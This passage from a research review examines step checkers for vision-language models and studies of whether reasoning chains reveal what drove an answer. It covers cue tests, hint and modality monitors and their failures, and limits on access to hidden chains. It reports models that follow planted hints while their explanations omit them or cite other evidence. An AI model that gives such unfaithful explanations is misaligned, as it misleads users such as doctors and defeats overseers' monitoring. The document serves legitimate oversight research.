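The new labels alone helped mostly on pictures like the program's own. On VisualProcessBench, the two methods helped more than the labels did. Gui and colleagues didn't train a version on the same pictures with Monte Carlo labels, so we can't tell how much of the labels' benefit comes from their accuracy. Some of it may come from extra training on diagrams.

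RelPRM is still far from reliable. It scored 68.4 on RelProcessBench, which averages its accuracy on correct steps and its accuracy on incorrect ones, so its average error rate across the two kinds is nearly a third. Its score fell from 70.3 on the simplest scenes to 65.8 on the hardest, and was 64.2 on wording it hadn't seen in training. Using RelPRM to choose among eight solutions raised InternVL2.5-8B's average accuracy to 42.7%, only 1.5 points higher than using VisualPRM.

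### Asking a question that doesn't give away the claim

Another approach is to let the checker gather evidence before it decides. In *TIM-PRM*, Kuang, Wang and colleagues (2025) first sampled 50 cases in which VisualPRM had misjudged a step and sorted 57 misjudgments by cause.

| Cause | Share (%) |
|---|---|
| Missed a false description of the image | 35.1 |
| Gave a low score to a harmless first step | 33.3 |
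| Missed a false fact or formula | 14.0 |
| Gave a low score to a correct final step | 10.5 |
| Other | 7.0 |

The second cause is expected with Monte Carlo labels, because few completions of a hard question succeed from any starting point. The PRM therefore learns to give even a restatement of the question a low score, and more accurate vision wouldn't fix this.

TIM-PRM addresses the first cause by using a second VLM as a tool. It writes a plan for checking the step, queries the tool about the image if necessary, compares the reply with the step, and gives a verdict. If the step claims that a graph is a parabola, TIM-PRM sends the question "What is the shape of the graph?" The tool never receives the claim, which might bias it towards agreeing. In one example, a step adds up a product's sales in four shops. TIM-PRM requests the four values, receives 119, 177, 116 and 159, and confirms the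 total of 571.

The 8-billion-parameter version of TIM-PRM scored 61.7 on VisualProcessBench. Kuang and colleagues compare this with 55.9 for VisualPRM, but a comparison with Qwen3-VL-8B, the model they started from, is more informative. Qwen3-VL-8B already scored 61.1, so their training added only 0.6 points. Training helped more with finding the first wrong step in a solution, though the scores were still low. TIM-PRM's F1 score on this task was 26.4, compared with 17.2 for Qwen3-VL-8B and 9.9 for VisualPRM.

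It is also unclear how much the open-ended questions contributed, because Kuang and colleagues didn't test a version that asks directly whether the claim is true. They did test the 2-billion-parameter version of TIM-PRM with tools of three sizes. It scored 60.7 with an 8-billion-parameter tool, 60.3 with a 30-billion-parameter tool and 58.6 with a 2-billion-parameter tool.

### Comparing claims with a list of facts

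Calling a tool at each step is slow, especially when a system has to rank eight long solutions. In *Grounding the Score*, Wang, Guan and colleagues (2026) extract the evidence only once per question, using a method called Explicit Visual Premise Verification (EVPV).

The model that writes the solution also lists the visual fact, if any, that each step relies on. Another VLM, which doesn't see the solution, lists the numbers, relations and structures it finds in the image. Software compares the two lists and gives each of the first model's claims a support score between 0 and 1.

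The comparison is fairly loose. A number counts as supported if it differs from the extracted value by less than 15% of the claimed value. If the extracted height of the orange bar is 53, a claim of 63 fails, since 10/63 is about 16%, but a claim of 60 passes. For relations, the published formula compares the relation type and object names but ignores the order of the objects, so "orange is greater than blue" and "blue is greater than orange" would get the same support. Reversed relations are among the errors that Gui and colleagues' program was designed to catch.

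EVPV then combines the support scores $p_1, \dots, p_M$ for the $M$ claims into one reliability score for the chain. Apart from a tiny constant that keeps the result above zero, this is

$$r = (p_1 p_2 \cdots p_M)^{1/M}$$

One unsupported claim brings $r$ close to zero. Step scores run from −1 to 1, and when $r$ is low, EVPV shrinks the score of every step that relies on the image towards zero, even if the step is true. Wang, Guan and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They also acknowledge that a model may fail to report that a step relies on the image.

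The checker EVPV-PRM scored 67.5 on VisualProcessBench. Its score fell to 62.1 without the extracted facts and to 59.8 when the facts were shuffled, so its performance depended on them. The method also improved general models prompted to act as checkers, raising Qwen3-VL-235B from 58.5 to 65.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 67.1 to 68.6.

The reliability score may not be the main reason for the improvement. Shrinking a positive score leaves it positive, so with a cutoff of zero, shrinking can't change a verdict from "correct" to "incorrect". The general models also received the list of extracted facts, which probably accounts for most of their improvement. If so, providing that list is both the simplest part of the method and the most useful for finding errors. Shrinking the scores can still change how solutions rank.

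### Which checker is best?

The published scores don't settle this. Gui and colleagues present RelPRM's 66.2 as the best in their comparison, but they leave out two higher scores, even though they cite both. One is EVPV-PRM's 67.5. The other is the 69.2 that *VRPRM* (Chen, Yue and colleagues, 2025) reports for a checker that writes out its reasoning before scoring. Gemini 2.5 Pro, with no special training as a PRM, also scored higher than RelPRM in Wang, Guan and colleagues' test.

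Differences of a few points between papers mean little. VisualPRM scored 62.0 in its developers' test and 55.9 in Kuang and colleagues', a wider gap than the one between RelPRM and VRPRM. Kuang and colleagues count steps with no real content as correct, while Gui and colleagues exclude them. Gui and colleagues also accept a step only if it scores above 0.8, while Wang, Guan and colleagues use a cutoff of 0.5. RelPRM scored the correct cosine calculation 0.807, so a slightly higher cutoff would have wrongly marked it as an error.

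The best evidence on stronger general models comes from a different kind of test, in which the checker has to say whether an error lies in perception, knowledge, understanding of the question, or reasoning. Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) built this test, *MMErroR*, by using GPT-5 to plant a single error in each of 1,997 chains, which experts then reviewed.

| Right type of error (%) | Told that there is an error | Not told |
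|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 66.7 | 61.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 64.3 | 58.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61.0 | 55.2 |

The human experts scored between 76.2% and 89.5% when told that there was an error. Every chain in the test contains an error, so the test can't measure how often the models would flag a correct chain as wrong. A model might also find the sentence that contains the error but put the error in the wrong category.

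### When the chain contains images

If a step returns a crop, the checker has to judge both whether the crop shows the right thing and whether the text describes it correctly. *What, Whether and How?* (Zhou, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 1,206 chains from DeepEyes, Pixel-Reasoner and two versions of ViGoRL, another open model that zooms in on images. Five people labelled the 12,714 steps and sorted the errors into seven types, such as missing an object, getting its colour wrong or misusing the zoom tool.

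Zhou and colleagues prompted 12 general models from 2024 and 2025 to act as checkers. Ovis2-34B had the highest F1 score of the models, 45.7, compared with 80.1 for people. LLaVA-OneVision-7B had the highest accuracy of the models, 52.4%, but approving every step would have scored 52.8%. Its F1 score was only 2.6 because it flagged almost no errors.

Most of the models were more accurate on text steps than on steps that extract an image. GPT-4o detected 52.9% of errors about attributes such as colour but only 4.6% of tool errors. Ovis2-34B, however, detected 57.5% of tool errors.

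The checkers Zhou and colleagues examined more closely also leaned towards approval. Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly identified 78.9% of the correct cases but only 38.8% of the incorrect ones. Its overall accuracy is less clear than this bias, because the two figures imply around 60% given the benchmark's mix of steps, while the main results list 36.8%.

Weak checkers still helped somewhat. Zhou and colleagues had three of the models choose the best of eight candidates for each next step as a chain was written. This raised accuracy by 1 to 8 points for most of the zooming models but did little for Pixel-Reasoner. A checker can help select better solutions while missing many individual errors, as with Monte Carlo labels in mathematics. Zhou and colleagues didn't test any dedicated PRM or the newest general models, which may do better.

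### Correct steps the model didn't use

Even a perfect checker would not show whether a chain is faithful, because it scores only whether the steps are correct. It would give full marks to correct steps even if the model copied its answer from a caption, and a low score to a chain that faithfully records a misreading.

Two of Zhou and colleagues' error types come closer to measuring faithfulness: answers that don't follow from the reasoning, and steps that are unnecessary because an earlier step already settled the answer. But the annotators could judge only what the chain contained, not whether the model used it. Ranking solutions by their step scores doesn't test this either, and a model trained to earn high scores could do so by writing correct steps it doesn't use.

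False visual claims are also still difficult to find in photographs, because a photograph lacks the scene data that Gui and colleagues' program uses, and its objects may be half hidden. RelPRM's gains carried over to VisualProcessBench, but that benchmark is mostly maths problems, and Gui and colleagues report no separate results for photographs.

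## Can a monitor tell from the chain what drove the answer?

A step checker can't show what influenced an answer, so a monitor, usually another AI model, reads the chain to try to find out. To grade a monitor, researchers need cases where they already know the influence, so they introduce it themselves.

As in the text-only studies of hints in exam questions, researchers add a cue, such as a caption that wrongly gives the difference between two bars as 25. They confirm that the cue changes the model's answers, then check whether the chains reveal its influence. When the question includes a picture, they can also put the cue in the image and ask the monitor whether the text or the image drove the answer.

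### Cues in the question and in the picture

Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2025), in *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, used 100 questions about which of two outlined objects is closer to the camera. Three of their text cues were a hint ("According to me, the answer is (A)"), asterisks around one option, and the order of the options. Three similar image cues were a hint written on the picture, a thicker outline around one object, and mirroring, which swaps left and right.

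Each question came in two versions, one with the cue pointing to the right answer and one with it pointing to a wrong one. The difference in accuracy shows how strongly the cue affected the model. For cues with a statistically significant effect, the researchers selected the questions the model got right with the helpful cue and wrong with the misleading one. GPT-4.1 then judged whether each chain relied on the cue, mentioned but dismissed it, or never mentioned it.

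The paper groups eight of the twelve models as trained without reinforcement learning. These eight almost never reported relying on a cue, however much it affected them. The other four (QVQ, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro) reported cues much more often, but they reported text cues more often than image cues, and direct hints more often than markings. They hardly ever mentioned the thicker outline or which side an object was on.

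Balasubramanian and colleagues suggest that models mention a cue when it seems a reasonable basis for an answer. Results on two sets of photographs fit this idea. In Waterbirds, the task is to tell water birds from land birds, and the background is sometimes misleading. Depending on the model, 41% to 94% of chains cited the background. In CelebA, the task is to say whether a celebrity has blond hair. Most of the blond people in the set are women, so a model could use gender as a shortcut. Eleven models never cited gender as a reason, and QVQ did so in 1% of cases.

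The CelebA result is weaker evidence that models leave out what influenced them, because it compares different photographs rather than the same photograph with and without a cue. For example, o4-mini was right on 93% of the photographs that fit the pattern and 86% of those that didn't. But blond men might be harder to classify for another reason, such as shorter hair, in which case the model relied less on gender than this gap suggests and had less to report.

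In some chains that didn't mention the cue, the model reasoned correctly towards one answer and then gave the other. In one, it wrote that a refrigerator looked smaller and more distant than a door, then concluded that the refrigerator was closer. These switches were more common when the cue pointed to the wrong answer. A monitor could flag them without any information about the cue, though it couldn't identify the cause. But they were less common with image cues, which the chains also mentioned less often.

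### Naming a cue and following it anyway

A chain that mentions a misleading cue is more informative than one that omits it, but the model may still follow the cue. In *Beyond What They Say*, Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B 50 questions about polygon colours that it had answered correctly without cues. When marks on the image indicated a wrong option, the model chose that option 44 times, and its explanation left out the marks in 40 of those cases. When a written hint also indicated that option, the model chose it 49 times, and its explanation mentioned neither cue in only 6 of those cases.

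Counting only the unexplained errors would show a large improvement, although the model made more errors overall. Of the 49 explanations, 35 mentioned only the written hint, and just 8 mentioned the marks. A monitor that found the hint could easily treat it as the whole explanation. The experiment doesn't show that mentioning a cue makes a model more likely to follow it, because the second cue also put more pressure on the model.

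Asking the model to be more open didn't make it more resistant to the cues either. On 40 of the polygon questions, the researchers told it to give its visual evidence and acknowledge any cues. Errors that mentioned neither cue fell from 6 to 0, but the model still chose the endorsed wrong option 39 times.

They also ran small tests on three newer commercial models, using both cues together. The table again includes only questions the model answered correctly without cues.

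| Chose the endorsed wrong option (without mentioning a cue) | Polygon colours | Recoloured photographs | Art style and visual similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 12 of 34 (6) | 0 of 48 | 19 of 22 (19) |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 15 of 36 (2) | 2 of 49 (0) | 19 of 21 (4) |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20 of 42 (0) | Not tested | Not tested |

GPT-6 Luna mentioned a cue in half of its errors on polygons but in none of its errors on art style and visual similarity. How often a model mentions cues on one task is therefore a poor guide to how often it will do so on another.

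### When the model settles on an answer

If a model's answer is already fixed before it writes its chain, the chain may only justify that answer. Sánchez Villegas and colleagues looked for this in 18 open models with 2 to 38 billion parameters, using questions on mathematics, physics and school science. Twelve of the models were instruction-tuned and six were reasoning-trained.

They asked for at most five reasoning steps, cut the chain off after each one, and measured the model's confidence in every answer option. With $x$ for the image and question and $c_1, \dots, c_t$ for the steps so far, the confidence in option $y$ is

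$$P_t(y) = \frac{p(y \mid x, c_1, \dots, c_t)}{\sum_{y'} p(y' \mid x, c_1, \dots, c_t)}$$

Here $p$ is the probability that the model's next token is that option's letter, and the sum runs over all the options.

Chains that led to right answers diverged early from those that led to wrong ones. Later steps mostly strengthened the option already ahead, and often the final answer was ahead before the model had written anything.

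In one problem, two straight lines cross, and the model has to find the angle opposite a 50° angle. The correct answer is 50°, which Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking favoured without a chain. After a first step that only restated the problem, it favoured 130°, and it never changed back. Two steps later, it claimed that the two angles add up to 180°, which is false for this diagram. The model already favoured 130° before it wrote this claim, so writing it did not cause the switch, though a reader of the chain would naturally think it did. The model may have misread the diagram from the start, in which case the claim describes the real cause but appears only after the model had switched to 130°.

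Early commitment is more typical of the ordinary models than of the reasoning-trained ones. On maths problems, the reasoning-trained models became steadily more accurate as the researchers kept more of the chain, while the ordinary models' accuracy changed little. The next table, calculated from the paper's counts, compares answers before and after the chain for two versions of Qwen3-VL-8B on 436 problems. In one condition the prompt states the full problem in text, and in the other the whole problem is in the picture.

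| Qwen3-VL-8B (%) | Right before the chain | Right after the chain | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct, problem in text | 62.4 | 77.5 | 58.5 | 11.0 |
| Instruct, problem in picture | 35.1 | 57.8 | 51.6 | 30.7 |
| Thinking, problem in text | 29.1 | 70.4 | 59.9 | 3.9 |
| Thinking, problem in picture | 24.8 | 58.3 | 49.4 | 14.8 |

Guessing would give about 25%, so the Thinking version could hardly solve these problems without a chain, and its chains can't just be justifications of answers it already had. For the Instruct version, the chain corrected fewer wrong answers and made more right answers wrong when the problem was in the picture. This contradicts the paper's statement that chains help ordinary models more as problems become more visual.

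When Sánchez Villegas and colleagues removed the five-step limit, the Thinking version took a median of six steps to settle on its right answers but only one to settle on its wrong ones. InternVL3.5-8B, also in its reasoning mode, had settled on at least half of its right answers before the first step, so reasoning training doesn't always delay commitment.

### A monitor that knows about the hint and one that doesn't

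The monitoring test used maths problems contained entirely in the picture, so the hint was the only text that could suggest an answer. It covered two ordinary models, Qwen2.5-VL with 7 and 32 billion parameters, and two reasoning-trained ones, Qwen3-VL-Thinking with 8 and 32 billion.

Each hint attributed a wrong answer to a Stanford professor, the user, a line of debugging output, or a bribed staff member. Each model answered every problem ten times with the hint and ten times without. The researchers kept only problems that the model got right more than half the time without a hint. The professor's hint changed answers more than the user's, and the debugging output had the weakest effect.

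Two monitors, both using Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct, then read the chains. The hint monitor was given the hint and judged whether the hint had influenced the answer. Its instructions required an explicit mention in the chain, so an answer that matched the hint was not enough. The modality monitor was not told about any hint and judged whether the model had based its answer on the image.

The score for both monitors comes from Guan, Wang and colleagues, who introduced it for text-only models in *Monitoring Monitorability* (December 2025). Its basic form is

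$$G^2 = \text{sensitivity} \times \text{specificity}$$

Sensitivity is the share of influenced answers that the monitor flags, and specificity is the share of uninfluenced answers that it does not flag. The monitor's score is the product of the two, so a perfect monitor scores 1.0. A monitor that flips a coin gets half of each kind right and scores $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$. One that flags every chain scores 0 because its specificity is 0.

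The score also has to allow for models that would have chosen the hinted answer anyway. The effect of the hint is

$$TE = P(\text{hinted answer} \mid \text{hint}) - P(\text{hinted answer} \mid \text{no hint})$$

Suppose a model gives the hinted answer 60% of the time with the hint and 10% of the time without it. The hint raises that rate by 50 percentage points, so it accounts for at least 50 of every 60 hinted answers. The score adjusts the monitor's sensitivity so that the monitor isn't penalised for failing to flag the other ten.

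The two monitors had opposite strengths. The modality monitor did better on the ordinary models, which seldom mentioned the hint but whose short chains often didn't match the image or their own answers. In one case, Qwen2.5-VL-7B calculated an angle of 55°, noted that this wasn't an option, and chose the hinted answer of 90°. The hint monitor found no mention of the hint, but the modality monitor flagged that the reasoning didn't support the answer.

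For the reasoning-trained models, the hint monitor did better because these models mentioned the hint more often. But the modality monitor often misclassified their long chains as visual reasoning. For example, Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking correctly calculated a length of $2\sqrt{3}$ and confirmed it with a second method, but then gave the professor's answer of 6. The modality monitor still classified the answer as based on the image.

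In this example, the model wrote openly that it was following the professor, so it is misleading to call the chain cover for overreliance on text, as Sánchez Villegas and colleagues describe such chains. Under its instructions, the monitor should not have counted an answer as visual if the model had abandoned its own observations. The chain contained the necessary information, but the monitor failed to use it. A better monitor could fix that, but no monitor can detect a cue that the chain omits and that has no other visible effect.

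The researchers also tried other monitors. InternVL3-38B was about as good at detecting hints but worse at telling whether text or image drove the answer. GPT-5.4-mini, which they describe as a stronger model, scored about the same as the original modality monitor, so a weak monitor is a less likely explanation for the poor scores. But they tested GPT-5.4-mini with only one kind of hint, on one ordinary and one reasoning-trained model, so the best current models might still do better.

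It is also unclear how much of the difference between the two groups comes from reasoning training. The ordinary models were from the Qwen2.5 generation and the reasoning-trained ones from Qwen3, so other changes between generations could have contributed. Testing the Instruct version of Qwen3-VL as well would have separated the two explanations.

Moving the hint into the picture usually made little difference to its influence or to the monitors' scores. The exception was the debugging hint, which had a clear effect in the picture but, as text, affected most models too little to test the monitors. The usual result seems to conflict with Balasubramanian and colleagues' finding that models mention hints less often when they are in the image. But the studies used different models and tasks, and a monitor's score isn't the same as the rate of mentions.

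The modality monitor worked under more realistic conditions, because in ordinary use nobody gives a monitor a list of possible cues. It did worse on reasoning-trained models, which are the ones people usually want to monitor.

### Explanations of chest X-rays

Suppose a referral note suggests pneumonia, and a VLM follows the note but explains its answer by describing a shadow on the X-ray. A doctor might take this as a second opinion, but the model has only repeated the note, so its answer isn't independent evidence even if the shadow is real.

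In *Evaluating Reasoning Faithfulness in Medical Vision-Language Models using Multimodal Perturbations*, Moll, Graf and colleagues (2026) tested six open-source and proprietary VLMs on questions about chest X-rays. They made controlled changes to the text and images, then scored the explanations on clinical accuracy, how well they identified what had influenced the answer, and whether they sounded appropriately confident.

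Some open-source models matched the proprietary ones in answer accuracy, but their explanations were much worse at identifying what influenced the answers. The proprietary models scored 25.0% on that measure and the open-source ones 1.4%. The scores for clinical accuracy were closer, at 36.1% and 31.7%. Text cues changed the explanations more than image cues did, and explanations that mentioned a cue didn't always fit the X-ray.

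Four radiologists helped check the automatic scoring. Agreement was measured with Kendall's tau-b, which is 1 when two raters rank everything in the same order and about 0 when their rankings are unrelated. Between the automatic scores and the radiologists, it was 0.670 for identifying influences, 0.387 for clinical accuracy and 0.091 for confidence. These figures were within the range of agreement among the radiologists themselves. The large difference in identifying influences is therefore fairly credible, but the small difference in clinical accuracy means little. Moll and colleagues urge caution about the confidence scores.

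Even the better group's 25.0% is too low for a doctor to assume that an explanation identifies what influenced the answer.

### What outsiders can read of commercial models' chains

Every method for monitoring a chain requires access to it, and the main AI companies don't release the chains of their hosted models. Anthropic tells developers that they see a summary, "never the raw chain of thought". According to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Fable 5.1*, the model's reasoning comes back empty by default. Developers can request a summary, or only short progress updates.

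AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions* (2026) notes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full reasoning, while the Claude 4 models return a summary. Anthropic summarises the reasoning to prevent misuse, according to its *Extended thinking*. Outsiders could therefore read the full chains of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the models in the best-known text-only hint tests, but not those of its successors.

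OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, which covers GPT-5.5, states that the company doesn't expose raw reasoning tokens but provides a summary if a developer requests one. Vercel, which provides access to various AI models, documents the same summary setting for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI does make full chains available for its open-weight model gpt-oss, as *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains.

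Google's *Gemini thinking* also offers summaries of the model's "raw thoughts". A Korean page of its documentation, *Gemini가 생각 중*, explains that each reasoning step comes with an encrypted record of the model's internal state and sometimes a summary in text or images. The summary can be empty, and the page gives "image latents" as an example of content that may have no text summary. A developer may therefore get nothing readable for some steps. The page doesn't explain how Gemini uses these latents, so it isn't evidence that Gemini reasons in latent visual tokens.

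A summary is a poor substitute for the chain in a cue test, because when it omits the caption, the chain may still have mentioned it. A summary that mentions the caption is useful evidence that the chain did too. Balasubramanian and colleagues had this problem with o4-mini, for which they had only summaries. They got Gemini to write out its reasoning in its answer, but that text may differ from the hidden chain.

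Outsiders also can't edit a hidden chain, for example by inserting a false sentence or deleting a step. With Claude Fable 5.1, if a developer replaces an image that came before the chain, Anthropic's software rejects the request or, if the developer prefers, drops the old reasoning. Developers with accounts created since 31 August 2026 therefore can't run tests that swap the picture but keep the old chain.

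Outsiders can still add a cue and measure how the answers change, which shows whether the cue influenced them but not whether the hidden chain mentioned it. They can also test the explanation that the user receives. *Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing for Faithfulness in Vision-Language Model Explanations* (Ding, Vasa and Ramadwar, 2025) describes a test that edits the visual features an explanation cites and checks how the answer and explanation change. On 120 questions, the test revealed substantial gaps between the features that models cited and those that affected their answers.

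If a model says it recognised a bus by its colour, for example, the tester can change the bus's colour. But the test covers only features the explanation mentions, so it would miss an unmentioned caption that influenced the answer.
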